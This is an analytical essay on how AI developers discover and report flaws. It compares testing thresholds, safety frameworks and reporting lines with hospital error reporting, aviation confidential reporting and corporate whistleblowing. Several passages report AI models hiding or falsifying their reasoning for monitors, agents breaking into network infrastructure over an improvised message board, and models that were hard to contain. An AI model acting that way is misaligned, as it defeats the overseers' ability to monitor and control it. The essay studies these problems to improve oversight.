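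The cancellation is the best evidence against the view that launches always take priority over safety findings. Voss (2026) had expressed that view two weeks earlier in the headline *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, although the article also reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run of one kind in August because of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. The decision to cancel was probably easier because OpenAI already had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before. The fallback plan would similarly have given it something to launch in 2024. It probably also helped that OpenAI had just spent a summer explaining what its agents did at Hugging Face.

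### What ethics and fairness staff report

News reports tend to cover dramatic cases and former employees. Interview studies of staff responsible for AI ethics and fairness give a better idea of everyday work, and those interviewed describe similar pressure.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom were responsible for bringing ethical principles into product development. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. Their concerns were also hard to quantify, while their colleagues had numerical goals. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off also had trouble putting their concern into numbers.

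Rakova, Yang and colleagues spoke to 26 practitioners at 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said their employers tended to take up problems after bad press or other outside pressure. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, who were planning tests of whether their products served some groups worse than others. Business priorities led these teams to focus on the groups that mattered most to paying customers, and the drive to deploy products widely made it harder to test them for all their users. A developer with few large customers in Vietnam might likewise leave long sessions in Vietnamese untested.

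The interviewees were small groups of volunteers, and people who care about ethics may notice obstacles to it more than their colleagues do. Most worked on fairness rather than dangerous abilities, and the interviews cannot show how many flaws they missed. But the interviews do suggest that launch pressure is neither new nor unique to OpenAI, the subject of nearly all the press reports.

### How a threshold can reward a weak test

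After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, even based on testers' impressions. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for deception and invented facts to track progress. The change gives testers' doubts more weight, but it also gives product managers a reason to care how hard the tests are to pass, because a failed test could delay a launch.

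Capability thresholds raise the same difficulty with higher stakes. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new model can give serious help with a cyberattack. If it can, a weak test would detect this ability half the time and a strong test 90 percent of the time. Neither test gives false positives, and the developer must delay the release if a test finds the ability.

The weak test would delay the release 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent of the time, and the strong test would delay it 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 percent of the time. A developer that wants to launch on schedule is better off with the weak test than the strong one, and best off with no test.

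Suppose that the developer may release the model only if the chance of danger after a clean result is below 5 percent. After a clean weak test, that chance is 0.15/0.85, or about 18 percent, so the developer can't release the model whatever the weak test finds. After a clean strong test, it is 0.03/0.73, or about 4 percent, so the developer can release it.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
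| Model is dangerous and the test misses it | 15% | 3% |
| Remaining chance of danger after a clean result | About 18% | About 4% |
| Chance of delay if only proven danger counts | 15% | 27% |
| Chance of delay if danger must be ruled out | 100% | 27% |

If a delay costs $200 million and the strong test costs $10 million more than the weak one, a developer that delays only when danger is proven has an expected cost of $30 million with the weak test and $64 million with the strong one. If the developer must instead rule danger out before release, the expected cost of using the weak test rises to $200 million, while the strong test's stays at $64 million.

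A developer that expects to pay for the consequences of a miss may choose the strong test even when only proven danger counts. In every 100 cases, the strong test prevents 12 dangerous releases that the weak test would let through. With these figures, it is worth the extra $34 million if each such release would cost the developer more than about $280 million in damages, lost customers and repairs. The developer's share of the harm may be well below that amount if most of it would fall on strangers who can't prove their case.

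If seven in ten models are harmless and the best available test detects the dangerous ability only 80 percent of the time, a model with a clean result still has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous. A requirement to rule out danger would therefore prevent any of these models from being released without safeguards, including the harmless ones. If the developer decides which tests count as strong, it can also run a weak test and describe it as strong, which is one argument for outside checks on test quality.

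Testers can run a weak test in good faith. They can leave in place a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, allow it one attempt at each task, or withhold the software tools that an attacker would use. Each choice has a respectable reason, such as wanting to test the model as customers will use it. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a narrow subject, is a stronger and more expensive way to find out what a model can do. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report for its o3-mini model mentioned only that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, and gave no such results for newer models. No standard required them, and OpenAI said that it followed best practices.

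### Which rule the safety frameworks use

Anthropic's framework came closest to requiring the developer to rule out danger. Under the versions in force from October 2024 until early 2026, the company had to treat a sufficiently advanced new model as having reached a capability threshold unless it could make a convincing case that the model had not. The tests had to account for what a realistic attacker could get the model to do, so poor elicitation weakened the case, at least if the people judging it noticed.

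The version that replaced it in February 2026 relies on risk reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers its models pose and argues that its safeguards are adequate. When it introduced the change, the company said that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it had expected, and the 80 percent test above has this problem. Voss calls the change a downgrade made under competitive pressure. An inconclusive test can still count against a model in a risk report, but the outcome now depends more on how persuasive Anthropic's leaders find their own company's argument.

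OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards once a model is judged to have reached the High or Critical level. This is closer to acting on proven danger, though the Safety Advisory Group may reach its judgment on incomplete evidence. OpenAI also treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound of the model's capability, which makes a low score less reassuring. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, on certain conditions, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which can make it easier for OpenAI to launch its own model.

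Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert level below each dangerous level of ability. A model that reaches the alert level triggers further assessment and a plan for safeguards. This margin protects against some weakness in the tests. It doesn't reverse the incentive against discovering dangerous abilities, since a model may never set off the alert if the tests don't draw out its full abilities.

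Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each applied safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google took similar precautions in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached an alert level for weapons-related knowledge.

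So developers do sometimes take precautions only because they can't rule out danger. But each of these models went on sale with its new safeguards, so the precautions didn't prevent the launch. It is easier to admit that danger can't be ruled out when the safeguards are already built. A framework faces a harder test when they don't exist yet, and GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the few known cases in which a developer seems to have given up a release for that kind of reason.

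### Models that stay inside the company

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (*Axios*, November 2026), Mills cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released, because the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

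OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many of the companies' thousands of employees share their view. Still, the reports describe flaws that staff have found and are arguing about, so the search for flaws has not failed completely.

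One reported flaw makes other flaws harder to find. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, a test that once detected a danger 90 percent of the time may now detect it much less often, even though no one chose a weaker test.

Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would remove the public launch date and the pressure to release before a competitor. But a developer also profits from using a model internally, and loses some of that benefit every day it waits. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff became four times as productive, on average, with Claude Mythos Preview. If that figure is taken at face value, a company that delays giving such a model to staff by one month loses three months of work at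 the old pace. Competitors with similar models gain in the meantime. Mills reports that some people also want the companies to sell products built on internal models without releasing the models themselves, which would bring back customers and launch dates.

A model used only inside the company would get much less outside scrutiny. It has no public users, such as bookkeepers who might notice a misdirected payroll file, no independent researchers looking for jailbreaks and usually no system card. California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how a model is used in developing other models. But Charnock and colleagues observe that neither specifies what a developer must disclose about its internal deployments. Staff can also start using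 a model within a day or so of its first tests, so a quarterly summary could come weeks or months later.

The Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." Developers may even test internal models less than the ones they release. OpenAI said only after the Hugging Face breach that it would run its safety benchmarks on models it doesn't release publicly, CyberScoop reports. The company also found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Staff who use a model without these protections may therefore face a more dangerous system than the public does.

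According to Axios, OpenAI staff let a test continue after the June 27 alert, when responders had already traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Under the company's new rules, staff receive an alert within 30 minutes, and unresolved issues automatically pause the work. This gives people who want a test to continue a reason to investigate, as long as staff don't learn to mark alerts as resolved too quickly.

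## What hospitals show about unreported errors

Hospital staff often have to judge whether a warning can wait, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 when they decided that one could. Hospitals are easier to study than AI developers because a patient's chart often records an injury even if nobody filed a report about it. Outsiders can read the charts, count the injuries and ask the hospital how many it knew of, but there is no comparable count for any AI developer.

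### How a nurse decides whether to report

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a second dose of a blood thinner because a colleague forgot to record the first. The patient bruises badly but recovers. The hospital expects its patient safety staff to receive an incident report, which is a short account of what happened.

The nurse first has to notice the error. Blood thinners often cause bruising, so she may blame the drug and never check for an earlier dose. If she does find the mistake, reporting it takes twenty minutes, and she has five other patients. Her manager may blame her or her colleague. She may worry that the patient's lawyer will obtain the report, although US law keeps some patient-safety records out of court. She may also doubt that anyone will act on it, and if someone does, it will mostly help future patients.

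*Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses* (2026) treats the personal risk of reporting, real or perceived, as the main obstacle. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) uses research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin to distinguish fear from futility, the belief that speaking up is safe but pointless. Confidential reporting to a body outside the employer, which US aviation uses, mainly reduces fear and does little to convince a nurse whose earlier reports went unanswered that another is worth filing.

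*This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) cites a Washington State Nurses Association survey in which half the nurses thought an error would be held against them. Close to a third hesitated to report errors because of punitive measures and senior managers' reactions. The association ran the survey shortly after a nurse in the state killed herself following a fatal dosing mistake, so fear may have been unusually high.

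### Comparing charts with incident reports

The best figures on unreported harm come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programs. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and physicians then read 420 cases in detail and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The harm ranged from temporary injuries to deaths, and not every event involved a mistake.

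HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded these events. Of the 293 events the hospitals answered for, they had recorded 40, or 14 percent. They did no better with the most serious events, recording 2 of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unrecorded deaths included four from excessive bleeding after treatment with blood thinners.

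Every hospital that answered had a reporting system. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, who said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it. An infection from a catheter develops over days and is common enough to seem normal.

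According to the administrators, staff probably did not see 62 percent of the harmful events as reportable. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Even if staff had reported all of those, the hospitals would have recorded only about 39 percent of the events.

These explanations came from managers about two years after the events. A manager may not know that a nurse kept quiet out of fear, and one who does know has little reason to tell a federal auditor. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much fear contributed.

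HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeats the study with patients discharged ten years later. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), the 770 Medicare patients in the sample had suffered 299 harm events among them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes some of what the hospitals did with the events they recorded.

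| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Events the hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Recorded | 14% | 35% |
| Not recorded | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 recorded events | 17 of 48 with enough information |
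| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The share of missed events fell from 86 to 49 percent, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one also takes other surveillance into account. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals most often caught the recorded events by reviewing medical records (54 percent) or through real-time patient monitoring (40 percent). Much of the improvement may thus have come from methods that don't depend on a nurse deciding to report, and staff may be hardly more willing to report events than they were in 2008.

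Hospitals said that staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, often because they were known complications or side effects. Another 20 percent were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, and about one in six were events that the hospital didn't normally record. A nurse who doesn't regard an injury as harm hasn't yet considered whether reporting it is worth the effort, so these answers only weakly support Lean Blog's view that they are a sign of futility more than fear. There is better evidence of futility in the earlier study, where only one in eight of the events that hospitals recorded led to a change of policy. A nurse who expected her report to change nothing would usually have been right.

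Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to outside authorities, but they reported only 5. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because it believed the patient already had it on arrival, although HHS OIG's physicians found that it had developed more than three days later. HHS OIG thinks confusion about the rules probably contributed to the underreporting. Medicare can cut a hospital's payments by 1 percent for failing to report such infections, but also for having too many of them, so hospitals have a reason to decide doubtful cases in their own favor.

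HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on a common definition of patient harm. The two agencies concerned accepted this, but HHS OIG lists none of the recommendations in its report as implemented.

### Why a better ward may report more errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a Harvard study of medication errors, expecting to find fewer errors on wards with better teamwork. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight nursing units, using staff surveys about each unit and its nurse manager, and error rates that trained investigators had measured separately. Units that rated their manager and their own performance more highly had higher rates of detected errors. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) illustrates how large the differences were with one unit that reports a drug error every 50 patient days and another that reports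 one every 500.

Edmondson argued that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors staff make and how willing they are to report them. Even trained investigators rely partly on staff to tell them what went wrong. An observer who didn't know the detected rates then visited the units. Staff spoke more openly about mistakes in the units where those rates were high. According to Harvard Magazine, one nurse in a punitive unit said her manager had made her feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad." In more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff.

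Edmondson calls this openness psychological safety, a shared belief that people can admit a mistake or ask a question without being humiliated or punished for it. She found that it is a characteristic of small groups, of perhaps 4 to 20 people, and depends heavily on their immediate boss. So a hospital or an AI developer can have an excellent written policy on speaking up and still have teams in which nobody does.

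Eight units is a small sample, and other explanations are possible. The best-run units may have treated the sickest patients, who receive more drugs, so staff have more chances to make a mistake. The study gives good reason to distrust comparisons based on reported errors alone, but it doesn't show that psychological safety reduces errors.

Suppose ward A makes 20 errors a month and reports 80 percent of them, while ward B makes 40 and reports 10 percent. Ward A reports 16 errors and ward B reports 4, so a hospital that ranks wards by their reports will praise the more dangerous one. If a new manager on ward B halves the number of errors and persuades staff to report 60 percent of them, the ward will report 12, and its record will look three times as bad even though its patients are safer.

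A hospital can't separate the two influences by counting reports, however carefully it collects them. HHS OIG could separate them because it had an independent list of events to check the reports against. Surveys that ask staff how their hospital treats mistakes provide another kind of evidence. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* summarizes the 2024 results from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), based on 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals. Eighty percent said their supervisors considered suggestions about safety and addressed safety problems, but only 64 percent said that leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes, emphasized learning and supported those involved.

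The hospitals, about 7 percent of the US total, volunteered their results, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* states that they are not representative of all US hospitals. On average, 52 percent of the staff at each hospital responded. Staff who feared reporting an error might also have avoided the survey, so the true figure for fair treatment could be lower.

### Offering compensation before a lawsuit

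Hospitals traditionally told injured patients as little as possible because they believed an admission would invite a lawsuit. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to do the opposite. It investigates injuries, explains to patients what happened, and apologizes and offers compensation if its care was at fault. If it believes its care was reasonable, it says so and defends itself in court.

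Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared Michigan's claims before and after the program was fully in place, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. Average spending on liability fell by more than half. The program may not have caused all of these declines, because malpractice claims were falling throughout Michigan in the later years of the study. The health system also employs its doctors and insures itself, so it can make an offer without persuading a separate insurer or a doctor with a separate lawyer.

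Later results are encouraging but less dramatic. Michelle Mello, Kachalia and colleagues followed a similar program at four Massachusetts hospitals, where only 5 percent of the cases it handled led to a claim or lawsuit. The median payment was $75,000. Kachalia and colleagues then compared the four hospitals with similar ones that had no program. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not worsen at any. This was a better test than Michigan's because it compared hospitals with and without the program over the same years.

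These results matter for discovery because a hospital that expects to be able to afford candor has less reason to avoid investigating. But a drop in lawsuits doesn't prove that staff report more errors. A study of the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago also measured reporting, and found that incident reports nearly doubled after the hospital adopted such a program, while claims fell by half. Here too, more reports could in principle mean more errors, but it would be odd for claims to fall by half if errors had doubled. However, the study covers only one hospital, and its program included several other changes.

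Most US states have passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Legislators hoped doctors would apologize more and patients would sue less. Benjamin McMichael and two colleagues tested this with eight years of data from a national insurer that covered 90 percent of the doctors in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference to claims against doctors who performed surgery, but doctors who did not regularly operate became more likely to be sued, and the average payment rose.

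McMichael and colleagues suggest that an apology can alert patients to an error they would otherwise not have known about. An apology law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still find a lawyer and use the chart to prove the error. Surgical errors are often obvious without an apology, which may be why surgeons saw little change. Michigan's patients also learned of errors, but they received an investigation and often an offer of money as well, neither of which an apology law requires. The studies therefore give little support to protecting a company's statements without changing anything else.

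### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was supposed to give a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, a sedative. When she couldn't find it in the medication cabinet, she overrode the cabinet's safeguards and took out a drug that causes paralysis. Murphey died. Vaught admitted the error as soon as she realized it, and the state board at first took no action against her, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. The hospital fired her eight days after she reported the error.

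Prosecutors said Vaught had made several errors that day and recklessly ignored her training. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught’s conviction?* reports that she received three years of probation. Federal inspectors had found that the hospital broke the law by not reporting the death to the state, but prosecutors did not charge the hospital. To a nurse following the news, Vaught, who reported the error, seemed to have fared far worse than the hospital that kept it from regulators.

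Nursing organizations predicted that the verdict would make staff hide mistakes. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN, 2022) warned that it would harm timely and honest reporting. Fortune (2022) quoted Gabe Wardi, a critical care specialist in San Diego, who had seen a sizable share of nurses change how they practiced.

Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some had already faced discipline or threats of discipline over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they hadn't reported them. Others had become warier of overriding a medication cabinet or said they would no longer accept a doctor's spoken instructions, even though waiting for a written order can delay treatment.

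The interviews explain well why one prosecution could frighten people who have never met the nurse involved, but they are weak evidence that reporting fell, because the nurses volunteered, knew the interview was about the case, and described what they or others might do. Paradiso (2022) points out in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses already feared individual blame for systemic errors before the verdict. Some hospitals also responded by assuring staff of their support after an error (ECRI, *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict*, 2022), and this may have offset part of the prosecution's effect.

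Dekeseredy and colleagues note that few studies have tried to measure the conviction's effects. Event reports in Pennsylvania, which collects them from all its hospitals, rose in 2024, so any drop in reports after the conviction either did not last or was outweighed by something else. As on ward B, the rise could mean more openness or more harm. HHS OIG's latest sample can't be used to tell which, because its patients left hospital more than three years before the trial. A new chart review of patients treated before and after March 2022 could answer the question.

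In March 2024, Kentucky became the first state to protect health workers from criminal liability for unintentional errors, with exceptions for conduct such as willful harm. The law does not protect them from losing their jobs, a threat the interviewed nurses also stressed.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

The closest parallel is probably that both groups treat harm as normal. Hospital staff left injuries out of their reports because they were known complications, and AI staff can just as easily dismiss an invented figure or a forgotten instruction as normal for models. In the payroll case, the executive took the lost prohibition for an ordinary quality problem. A list of reportable events helps with the items on it, as the record on patient falls suggests, but staff may pay less attention to everything else. A developer whose list covers weapons and hacking could easily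 miss a problem like the one with the payroll file.

Developers have much better records than hospitals, because the log of a model's session can contain every word and action, while a chart contains only what a busy nurse chose to write down. Anthropic found its three security incidents in old test runs in about two days, whereas HHS OIG published its latest findings almost seven years after the patients left the hospital. A developer could copy the HHS OIG method at modest cost. Reviewers would read a random sample of sessions, list every flaw they find and check how many already had a ticket.

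Reviewing a random sample would work for common flaws. About a quarter of Medicare patients suffer harm in hospital, so a sample of 770 is plenty. But suppose one session in 10,000 is a long one in Vietnamese, and the model loses a prohibition in one out of 200 of those. The flaw then occurs in one session in two million, and a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.5 percent chance of including it. The reviewers would also have to recognize it.

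A developer can get around this by planting flaws and counting how many its testers find. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. Such tests measure whether testers can find a flaw when they know there is one, but not whether they would look without being told to or report what they found.

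Another check is to count how many of the flaws found by users and outside researchers the developer had already recorded. A developer that knew of 80 percent of them is probably searching well, regardless of how long its own list of flaws is. If it knew of only 10 percent, a short list should worry its directors. The method misses flaws that only insiders could find, and it relies on the developer's own answers, just as the hospital studies relied on the hospitals'. Outsiders can't demand the developer's logs to check those answers, whereas HHS OIG could have its own physicians read the charts.

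Michigan's program is harder to copy because disclosure is least likely to save money when the victims would otherwise never have found out. A hospital knows which patient it injured, and that patient may well sue, so the hospital gains something by talking to her first. The employees whose salaries leaked may never learn that a model sent the file. The developer would have to search its logs for them and then tell them they had a claim, much as an apology can alert a patient to an error.

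Blame should deter AI testers less than it deters nurses. A nurse often has to report her own mistake and can lose her license over it, while a tester has no license to lose and usually reports a flaw in something that hundreds of people built. But testers lack a licensing board that expects them to report and a long-established profession that will protest on their behalf. Many AI staff also own shares in their employer, so a finding that delays a launch can cost them money even if nobody blames them.

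A single report can do far more good at an AI developer than at a hospital. When a hospital learns that nurses confuse two drugs, it has to retrain its staff or rearrange its cabinets, and other hospitals may have to discover the same problem on their own. If the contractor who noticed the payroll email had opened a ticket, one change to how the model carries instructions forward could have protected every customer. For the same reason, a missed flaw keeps recurring wherever people use the model. Staff who doubt that reporting changes anything may be easier to persuade at a company that can fix a problem everywhere at once, provided someone tells them when it has done so.

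## Independent reporting lines for staff who find flaws

Most flaws need no special reporting line, because an employee can tell a manager, who has someone fix the problem. But if the manager has a launch to protect or would rather not know, the employee has to find someone else to tell.

### What makes a reporting line independent

A reporting line is independent if the person who receives a report loses nothing by taking it seriously. That depends mostly on who sets the recipient's pay and who can dismiss them. A safety lead whose bonus depends on the head of product has a reason to understate a flaw, even if she is honest. It also helps if the recipient can go to the board or a regulator when executives disagree. People who report flaws also need to hear what came of their reports, or they may not report the next one.

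Suppose the contractor who noticed the payroll email wants to report it properly. A safety team under the head of product would understand the problem at once and might fix it that day, but the head of product is also responsible for meeting the launch date. Internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules, normally report to a committee of the board. They could ask why nobody tested long sessions in Vietnamese, but they might first need a week to learn what a session summary is. An anonymous channel would hide the contractor's name, but if only three people read Vietnamese transcripts, his manager can guess who reported the problem. A regulator is independent of the company but can't open the logs to check his report.

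| Who receives the report | Who controls the recipient's pay and job | Can the report reach the board or a regulator? | Does the reporter learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team under the head of product | Head of product | Only if executives pass it on | Usually, in the course of work |
| Internal audit | A board committee | Yes, the board | Often only in general terms |
| Anonymous channel | Depends on who reads the reports | Depends on the company's rules | Only if the system allows replies |
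| Regulator or other outside body | Nobody at the company | Yes | Often not |

The fraud at the telephone company WorldCom shows why a second reporting line matters. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported to chief financial officer Scott Sullivan on everyday matters and to the board's audit committee on her findings. When her team began examining odd accounting entries, Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit. She carried on and went to the committee, and WorldCom soon admitted to $3.8 billion in false accounting that Sullivan had directed. If he had been her only boss, continuing would have meant defying the one person who could judge her work. Auditors who give in and stop looking don't become well known, though, so one success is weak evidence of how often the arrangement works.

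AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that AI developers should set up internal audit teams, partly to give the board a more accurate picture of risk and partly to give whistleblowers someone to contact. These teams would need people who understand both auditing and machine learning, and would have to compete with the developer's own research groups to hire them.

Anonymity makes reports harder to investigate. According to NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines for employers, investigators in recent years have confirmed roughly a third of anonymous reports and about half of signed ones. Some anonymous reports may be careless or malicious, but investigators also have more trouble asking an unknown person exactly what they saw. A system that lets investigators send questions without learning the reporter's name solves part of this problem.

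### How aviation keeps reports confidential

US aviation has had an outside reporting line for fifty years. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines.

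The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA still funds.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA. The form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and telephone number. Experienced aviation staff read each report and may call the reporter to ask for details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and mails it back, keeping no copy. Before adding the report to a public database, NASA removes the names of people and companies and replaces the exact date with the month. If a report points to an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it, but it can't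 order anyone to act.

The FAA waives some penalties for people who file reports. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude because she set the autopilot wrongly, and a controller notices. The FAA may not use her report as evidence against her, but it already has the radar record. If she filed within ten days, she can show the stamped strip as proof, and the FAA will not fine her or suspend her license.

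The waiver covers only unintentional violations and excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a pilot is not competent to fly. Anyone the FAA has found in violation of its rules in the previous five years is ineligible. Even when the waiver applies, the FAA can put the violation on the pilot's record. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

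NASA receives around 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports is good evidence that aviation staff trust the system, but it can't show how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports don't show how often a problem occurs, since people choose what to report, and a pilot who fears a penalty has an extra reason to file.

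It would be hard to give AI testers the same protection. The FAA can waive a penalty because the FAA imposes it, but a tester mainly fears punishment by her employer, and the waiver doesn't stop an airline from disciplining a pilot either. It is also easier to keep a pilot anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, while a report about how an unreleased model summarizes long sessions might have come from one of only five people. If NASA removed enough detail to protect those five, other developers might not learn where to look for the flaw.

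### Do companies with busier hotlines get sued less?

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published the best-known study of internal whistleblowing, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, in 2020. NAVEX gave them records of well over a million reports that employees of roughly a thousand US public companies made through its systems. They compared how much each company's staff used the system with the lawsuits and government fines the company later faced.

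Companies with more reports had fewer legal problems. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent less money paid in settlements. The difference in settlements may be larger because early reports help a company stop problems before they become expensive, but a few very large settlements could also change that figure a lot.

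Edmondson found that better hospital units recorded more errors, which suggests that a staff hotline with no reports is a worse sign than one with many.

The study can't establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Stubben and Welch accounted for differences such as company size, but a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. If so, a badly run company that installed a hotline would gain much less. All the companies in the sample had already bought a reporting system, so the results are weak evidence about companies without one. A large share of hotline reports also concern how people treat each other at work. An employee who reports a bullying manager has experienced the problem herself, but a tester who reports a strange result may not be sure it is a flaw.

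### What AI developers promise their staff

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked about 85 percent of his family's net worth by refusing. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

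The next month a group of current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half signed anonymously. They asked developers not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. According to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies.

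Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in protest, also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at the company who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Such a problem would start earlier than whistleblowing, because a researcher who expects never to be able to publish a result has less reason to look for it.

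In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it promises an anonymous hotline and protection from retaliation. In a 2025 review of leading AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that it did so only after the press reported on the exit agreements. Under Anthropic's October 2024 framework, staff could report breaches anonymously, and the company ruled out exit agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

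OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, which VentureBeat describes as an attempt to meet safety concerns on the company's own terms. Altman was one of its first members, so an employee who brought it a complaint about his decisions would have been complaining partly to him. He left in September 2024, and OpenAI then made it a board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, with the power to delay a release. Formally, it resembles the audit committee that Cooper went to at WorldCom. But part-time directors learn mostly what executives and staff choose to tell them, so the committee's value for discovering flaws depends on whether testers can reach it directly.

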